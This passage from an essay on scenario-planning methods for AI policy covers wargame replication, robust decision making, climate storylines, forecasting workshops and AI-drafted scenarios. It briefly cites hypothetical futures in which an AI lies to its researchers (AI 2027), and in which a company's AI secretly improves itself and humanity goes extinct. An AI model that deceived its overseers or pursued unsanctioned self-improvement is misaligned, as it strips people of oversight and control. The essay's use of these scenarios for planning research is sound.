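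Repeating the game cannot correct an error that every group shares. In Green's game about a protest by artists, only 29% of the groups reached the government's real decision, to give in to the artists' demands. The most common result was a compromise. A manager who saw one game would probably have predicted the wrong outcome, and seeing all 14 would have increased the manager's confidence in a wrong prediction. In each of the other five conflicts, most groups reached the right outcome, so repeats help when the description leads most players to the right outcome.

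How often to replay a scenario depends on how much work it takes to write and play. Green estimated that a good description of a conflict takes an experienced person about 40 hours. Once the description is written, a role-play by six students costs about as much as one hour of an expert's time. In RAND's exercises, 12 officials spend two hours each, or 24 hours in all. Suppose a team has 200 hours, and each scenario contains one important problem that players notice in 30% of runs and that no other scenario would reveal. The table gives the average number of problems the team would find.

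| Scenarios written | With student players | With officials |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 0.9 (six runs) |
| Two | 2.0 | 1.2 (five runs in all) |
| Three | 3.0 | 0.9 (one run each) |
| Four | 3.9 (ten runs each) | 0.3 (one run in all) |

A team does best with a few short scenarios, each played more than once. If players are easy to recruit, it should write as many scenarios as it can while leaving time to play them all several times. If the players are officials, it should write two and play each at least twice. It would be foolish to play a scenario that takes a year to write, such as *AI 2027*, only once, because another run takes almost no time by comparison.

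Green's results suggest that students may be good enough for some purposes. For the steel company's case, he had some groups give the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people good with numbers. Those groups were right five times out of eight, and groups with random roles were right five times out of nine. His thesis also found that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy. But an AI crisis involves technical facts that students may not know, and if the aim is to prepare officials, the officials themselves need to take part. A team could use students to find out which turns of a scenario produce the most disagreement, then use the officials' two hours on those.

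Longer games do not necessarily teach more. One person who played both the AI Futures Project's exercise, which takes at least six hours, and a 90-minute game on a similar theme thought they had learned about as much from each. That is one person's impression, but researchers could test it by giving players of each game the same planning problem afterwards.

Organisers can also vary the scenario partway through a single exercise. In the second turn of the European exercise, a rival released a model that anyone could download, as capable as the first and with few safeguards. The officials could no longer solve the problem with the demands they had planned to make of the company they funded. Such a change takes little writing, and it tests whether a plan depends on one assumption about who controls the technology. Similarly, the organisers of Dark Winter could have told the players halfway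 through that each patient was infecting three people, and asked what they would now do with their vaccine.

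## Can many rough scenarios pick out the few worth detail?

The organisers of Dark Winter could have changed one doubtful number by hand. Most plans depend on several such numbers, and officials cannot act out every combination, but a computer can run through thousands of them. Robert Lempert, David Groves, Benjamin Bryant and others at RAND have developed a method called *robust decision making*, which starts with many rough scenarios and adds detail at the end.

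The method grew out of an argument about computer models. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the battle modellers there to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered how anyone could get insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. One answer is that such a model can still show what would have to happen for a plan to fail.

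*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as running the analysis "backward". An ordinary analysis predicts the future and then picks the best plan for it. In robust decision making, decision makers first propose a plan and agree on what would count as failure. Analysts run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. In a step called *scenario discovery*, a statistical program then searches the results for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. The analysts turn those conditions into a scenario, the planners revise the plan, and the process repeats. An early demonstration, *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, applied these steps to pollution control.

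### The helpline in sixteen futures

Suppose the tax office's director wants to move the helpline to a building with room for 400 people. The office still gets 20,000 calls a day, and each staff member can talk for 400 minutes a day. The director doesn't know what share of calls AI will answer or how long the remaining calls will last on average. The table shows how many staff the office would need.

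| Share of calls that AI answers | Remaining calls last 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 300 | 450 | 600 | 750 |
| 60% | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| 80% | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |

The building is too small in seven of the 16 futures. Those seven include all six futures in which AI answers 40% of the calls or fewer and the rest last at least 15 minutes.

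A real analysis would use many more futures. If a computer picks 10,000 combinations at random from the same ranges, with every value equally likely, the building is too small in about 5,200 of them. About 4,900 futures meet two slightly looser conditions: AI answers no more than 60% of the calls, and the remaining calls last at least 14 minutes. The building is too small in about 4,400 of these, so the two conditions cover about 85% of the failures, and about one in ten of the futures that meet them is not a failure. More conditions would fit the failures better but would be harder to explain to the director.

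The computer treated every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic, so the 5,200 failures do not mean that the plan has a 52% chance of failing. The method shows which futures matter, but someone still has to judge how likely they are.

Writing the story helps with that judgment. Today's calls take 200,000 minutes a day. If AI only takes the easy calls, that total cannot rise, so the office would never need more than its current 500 staff. The five futures that need 600 or more are possible only if something makes calls longer. For example, AI might give callers wrong advice that staff then have to correct. The table couldn't show this because it treated the two quantities as unrelated. The director now knows to ask the AI supplier about wrong advice, and to check whether people who have already talked to the AI take longer to help.

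### A water plan and an insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan for the next 25 years did not account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures that varied six uncertain quantities. The plan failed in about 120 of them, where failure meant costing at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate.

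High costs came from a combination of three conditions. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaked into the ground had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to hit imported water harder than expected. A planner who wrote three scenarios, each with only one of these problems, would have concluded that the plan was safe.

RAND also tested a version of the plan in which the agency would check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had grown too large, and act if it had. That change alone cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency adopted it, along with some early spending on recycling and storage, which cut failures to 25.

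The other case was a political dispute. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress promised to compensate them for very large losses. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the promise, and members wanted to know if it saved taxpayers money. RAND's model had 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack that cost more than $40 billion and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners.

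The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the promise would be expensive, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the conclusion. A scenario writer could have spent months on the other 15 quantities without changing the result. Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed to the debate, though they are judging their own work.

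Sometimes planners control one of the important quantities. For Los Angeles's water-quality plan, these were the change in heavy rainfall and the share of land that is paved. Lempert (2021) reports in *Climate change and power planning in the PNW* that climate change could make the city miss its goals, but that carrying out its stormwater plan would remove that risk.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, asked experts to compare scenarios found in this way with scenarios written by the usual methods. The experts found the written ones easier to understand and most useful for defining a problem. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were better for weighing options and choosing. The researchers collected only opinions and did not test whether the experts made better choices. Gong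 and colleagues found that scenarios drew people's attention to the worst cases, so a collection of futures in which a plan fails may also make people too pessimistic about the plan.

### Where AI strategy has a model and where it doesn't

The helpline example works because nobody doubts the formula: calls times minutes per call, divided by how long one person can talk. Water agencies have models that are nearly as well tested. But nobody has a comparable formula for whether a treaty, a liability law or a safety test would keep AI under human control. Analysts could invent one, but the results would mostly repeat the guesses they put into it, and 10,000 runs might make those guesses look like evidence. Models are also expensive to build, which already puts the method out of reach for many planners in better-understood fields.

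Some parts of AI strategy have rough models. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists research that would help test the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. It includes an estimate that the rapid run-up to superintelligence would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% chance that the slowdown is between 3.5 and eight times.

This is enough for a crude version of scenario discovery. Suppose an open race to superintelligence would take one year and a secret project had a tenth of the race's computing power. The project would take six years on the central estimate, with a range of 3.5 to eight. The deal in *AI 2040* lasts 11 years, so an undetected project would finish before the deal ended in every case. If the project had only a hundredth of the computing power, and each tenfold cut slowed it by the same factor, it would take 36 years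 on the central estimate and about 12 on the lowest. The deal would then end before the project finished.

So a scenario about cheating is most worth writing for a secret project somewhere between those two sizes. The calculation leaves a lot out. For example, the deal makes AI research public, which would also help the cheats. Larsen says the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects, but he thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably.

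### One flood, studied closely

Some climate scientists study a single course of events in detail, even though they have many simulation models. The usual approach is to run several models many times, as an *ensemble*, and present the spread of results as probabilities. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) argue in *Storylines* that this can mislead, because the models share errors and an average can hide real disagreement. If half the models showed a region's winters becoming 20% wetter and half showed them 20% drier, the average would show no change, which no model predicts.

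They also propose studying *storylines*, which are courses of past or possible future events that obey the laws of physics throughout. Scientists don't assign them probabilities beforehand, and usually consider more than one.

Their main example is a flood in the Swiss Alps. A cold front brought heavy snow from 8 October 2011, and two days later a warm front arrived with a long band of very moist air. Rain melted the new snow, and the runoff flooded two valleys and set off mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Weather models had missed the event, partly because they did not capture a small local air current that more than tripled the rain on some slopes. Afterwards the Swiss built a dyke to protect the tunnel and reshaped the river.

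Scientists can then ask how the same weather would unfold in a warmer climate. Warmer air carries more moisture, so more rain would fall. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground sends more water straight into the rivers, although winter snow is also colder and harder to melt. Scientists are fairly sure how heat and moisture will change but much less sure about the winds, so they can hold the winds fixed and study the rest. Someone planning for AI could similarly take the theft of a company's best model as given and ask what would limit the damage.

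Shepherd and colleagues also argue that people respond better to an event they can picture than to a statistic. Their evidence from New York is mixed. From 1995 onwards, official studies described how particular imaginary hurricanes would flood the city's transport system. New York still opened a subway station costing about $550 million in one of the danger spots in 2009, without substantial flood defences, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. But the studies led the transit authority to take signal equipment out of the tunnels before the storm, and most of the subway was running again within about a week, when it might have taken a month. The concrete stories seem to have prompted this cheap precaution but not expensive flood defences.

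Critics of storylines mostly object to their use in explaining past disasters. *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?* (García-Portela and Maraun, 2023) discusses the climate scientists Stott and Allen's charge that the method could exaggerate the role of climate change. Suppose a storm drops 107 millimetres of rain but would have dropped 100 in a cooler climate. The storyline shows that warming made this storm 7% wetter. But if warming has also made such storms half as common, the region may now be safer from heavy rain.

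García-Portela and Maraun reply that a storyline does not necessarily overstate the effect and can understate it. The rival method, which estimates how much climate change has altered the probability of a type of event, relies on models that are unreliable about winds and faces much the same objections. But the two methods answer different questions, and a government choosing which danger to spend money on needs both answers. A detailed story about a stolen AI model can suggest how to contain the damage, but it cannot show that preventing theft deserves more money than preventing AI-assisted fraud.

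AI planners also lack the strict check that physics provides. Climate scientists can reject a storyline in which the air releases more water than it holds, but scenario writers have to argue about whether a government would sign a treaty. According to *Varieties of approaches to constructing physical climate storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, 2023), scientists who start from a recent disaster usually study at least two storylines, the one that happened and one in which they change something. AI planners could do the same with a real security breach, working out what would have happened with a more capable AI. This would take fewer guesses than a scenario that begins in 2030.

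### Forecasters instead of a model

Planners without a simulation model can ask people to estimate what the model would have calculated. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports on a two-day workshop with about 20 experts and professional forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held the workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI.

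The organisers first built four futures for 2030 by varying how fast AI takes off and whether companies and countries cooperate. In "The Pause Perdures", society decides to stop AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5. In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls the only superintelligence and prevents anyone else from building one. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems, until the population is falling sharply and few people realise it. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly has its AI improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

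Experts then listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each future. The organisers looked for policies that might affect the 20 or so most important developments, and turned these into questions. Many were conditional, asking how likely one event would be with and without another. In the table, an *API* is the channel other programs use to access an AI model. The restrictions would stop AI agents from using it to improve themselves, and the export controls would stop Americans from publishing the most powerful models.

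| Event | Condition | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for training by 2025 | A moderate AI disaster happens first | 10% | 30% |
| More than ten leading AI developers in 2030 | Limits on computing power | 51% | 68% |
| AI agents improve their own software | API restrictions | 90% | 67% |
| AI agents improve their own software | API restrictions and export controls together | 90% | 60% |

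These answers can help a scenario writer choose where a story should branch. A disaster that triples the chance of regulation is a good place, because what follows depends on it. The forecasters also gave such a disaster an 80% chance of happening by 2030. They were asked about a disaster serious enough for a senior leader of a major power to voice concern.

The policy answers are harder to use. The forecasters gave API restrictions a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027. If a campaign raised that to 17%, the overall chance of self-improvement would fall by only about two percentage points. Even that small drop assumes the restrictions cause the whole difference between 90% and 67%. Governments may be more likely to pass them when everyone is already cautious, and AI might then be less likely to improve itself even without the restrictions.

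Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred warns readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative. Two of the forecasts now look too low. The group gave a 15% chance that companies would have to report large training runs by 2026, but President Biden ordered them to do so in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. It gave a 45% chance that an open-source model would equal GPT-4 by 2027, and downloadable models passed that level well before then. Two forecasts are too few to judge the group's accuracy, but it underestimated the pace of AI policy in one and of AI progress in the other.

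The report gives no probabilities for the four futures, so the exercise identified promising places to add detail but did not establish which future deserved most of it. The Pause Perdures group wrote its story out anyway. In it, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, the scandal leads to a treaty, and China signs in return for access to computing power.

*Threshold 2030* describes a later exercise that Metaculus ran with Convergence Analysis in October 2024. Thirty economists, policy experts and forecasters considered the economic effects of three levels of AI progress and produced more than 100 pages of raw material in two days. A short set of scenarios can evidently get a lot of detail out of experts quickly if it lets them fill in the specifics of their own field.

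### One history, several endings

Branching combines depth with breadth in less time than writing separate scenarios. Suppose the shared history of a scenario takes eight months to write and each ending takes two. One scenario with two endings would take 12 months, whereas two separate scenarios would take 20. Kokotajlo and colleagues did roughly this for *AI 2027*. They finished the "race" ending without aiming for any particular outcome, then wrote a second branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

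Sharing one history between two endings saves work, but if that history has a 30% chance of being close enough to guide decisions, neither ending helps in the other 70% of futures. Where the story branches also affects which decisions it can inform. *AI 2027* splits after researchers catch the AI lying to them, which suits a reader who wants to know whether OpenBrain should slow down. A government deciding how much to spend on protecting AI models from spies learns less, because China steals the model in both versions, and the government needs a branch in which the theft fails.

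*AI 2040* branches by policy, comparing the plan AI Futures Project recommends with four others that represent the main ways the United States might respond to superintelligence. It covers those four in far less depth. Larsen wants to go further, with a large set of competing detailed scenarios. His candidates include a halt of several years, strict regulation at home before any treaty, limits on the number of chips each country owns, and a single international project.

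Larsen also suggests variants of the recommended plan with important changes. The researcher Tom Davidson had objected that the plan lets a huge stock of chips build up while rules bar their use for the most dangerous research. If the rules collapsed, companies could quickly redirect the chips. A variant could limit the chips themselves, which Larsen thinks would also be easier to enforce. Writing it would take much less work than a new scenario, though fewer chips would also slow economic growth, so much of the story would have to change.

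Changing one assumption at a time would have missed the water plan's high costs, which came from three conditions together. A plan with ten important assumptions has ten single variants but 45 pairs, too many to write as long stories. A team could describe each pair in a sentence, then write out the few that seem to make the plan fail.

### What happens when AI writes the story

Detailed scenarios may be getting faster to produce. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how Fazer, a Finnish food company, used AI to produce scenarios in 2024, and Unum, a British insurer, did so in 2025. Staff gave workshop notes to a language model, which drafted the stories, and another tool turned the stories into short videos. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time to produce the stories and videos by half at Fazer and by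 40% at Unum. They expect newer models to save more time.

Drafting is only part of the work, so if it takes a quarter of a project's time, halving it saves an eighth of the total. Fazer still put 20 senior staff in a two-day workshop and asked outside experts to review the results. Unum's team read the original sources because it did not trust the AI's account of them. For a project like *AI 2040*, checking the claims and working out the consequences probably took much more time than writing the prose.

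Both companies also saved time without AI by writing scenarios only about assumptions their managers already held. Fazer's planners interviewed managers, listed 15 beliefs about the future that the company's strategy relied on, and chose the most important few with the management team. This resembles scenario discovery, with managers' judgment in place of the simulation. Officials could do the same for the training scheme by listing their own assumptions, such as steady income tax receipts, and writing scenarios in which the important ones fail.

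Using AI to write scenarios quickly brings back the problem that vivid stories seem likelier than they are. One of Fazer's prompts asked the AI to make a description "more captivating", which may raise readers' estimates of the scenario's likelihood without giving them new evidence. Another asked for reasons why the scenario might not be plausible, which is closer to the remedy that worked with the firefighters. People who let AI write the story may also miss contradictions they would have found by writing it themselves, which is how the AI Futures Project found the missing verification technology.

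AI could change the choice more by playing roles in wargames. A team with 200 hours should write only two scenarios if officials are the players. If AI systems played every role at almost no cost, the team could write five and run each one hundreds of times. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, and more runs cannot correct a shared mistake, as the artists' protest showed.

Researchers could use Green's method to test AI systems by having them act out disputes that ended too recently to be in their training data, then comparing their accuracy with the students' 62%. To test AI as a scenario writer, they could give it a plan that analysts had already simulated, with the results still unpublished, and check whether its stories included the combination of conditions that made the plan fail. A model that passed could then explore hundreds of futures to look for weaknesses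 in a plan that has no simulation. Officials, who might have time for 40 pages, would read only the stories in which their plan fails.
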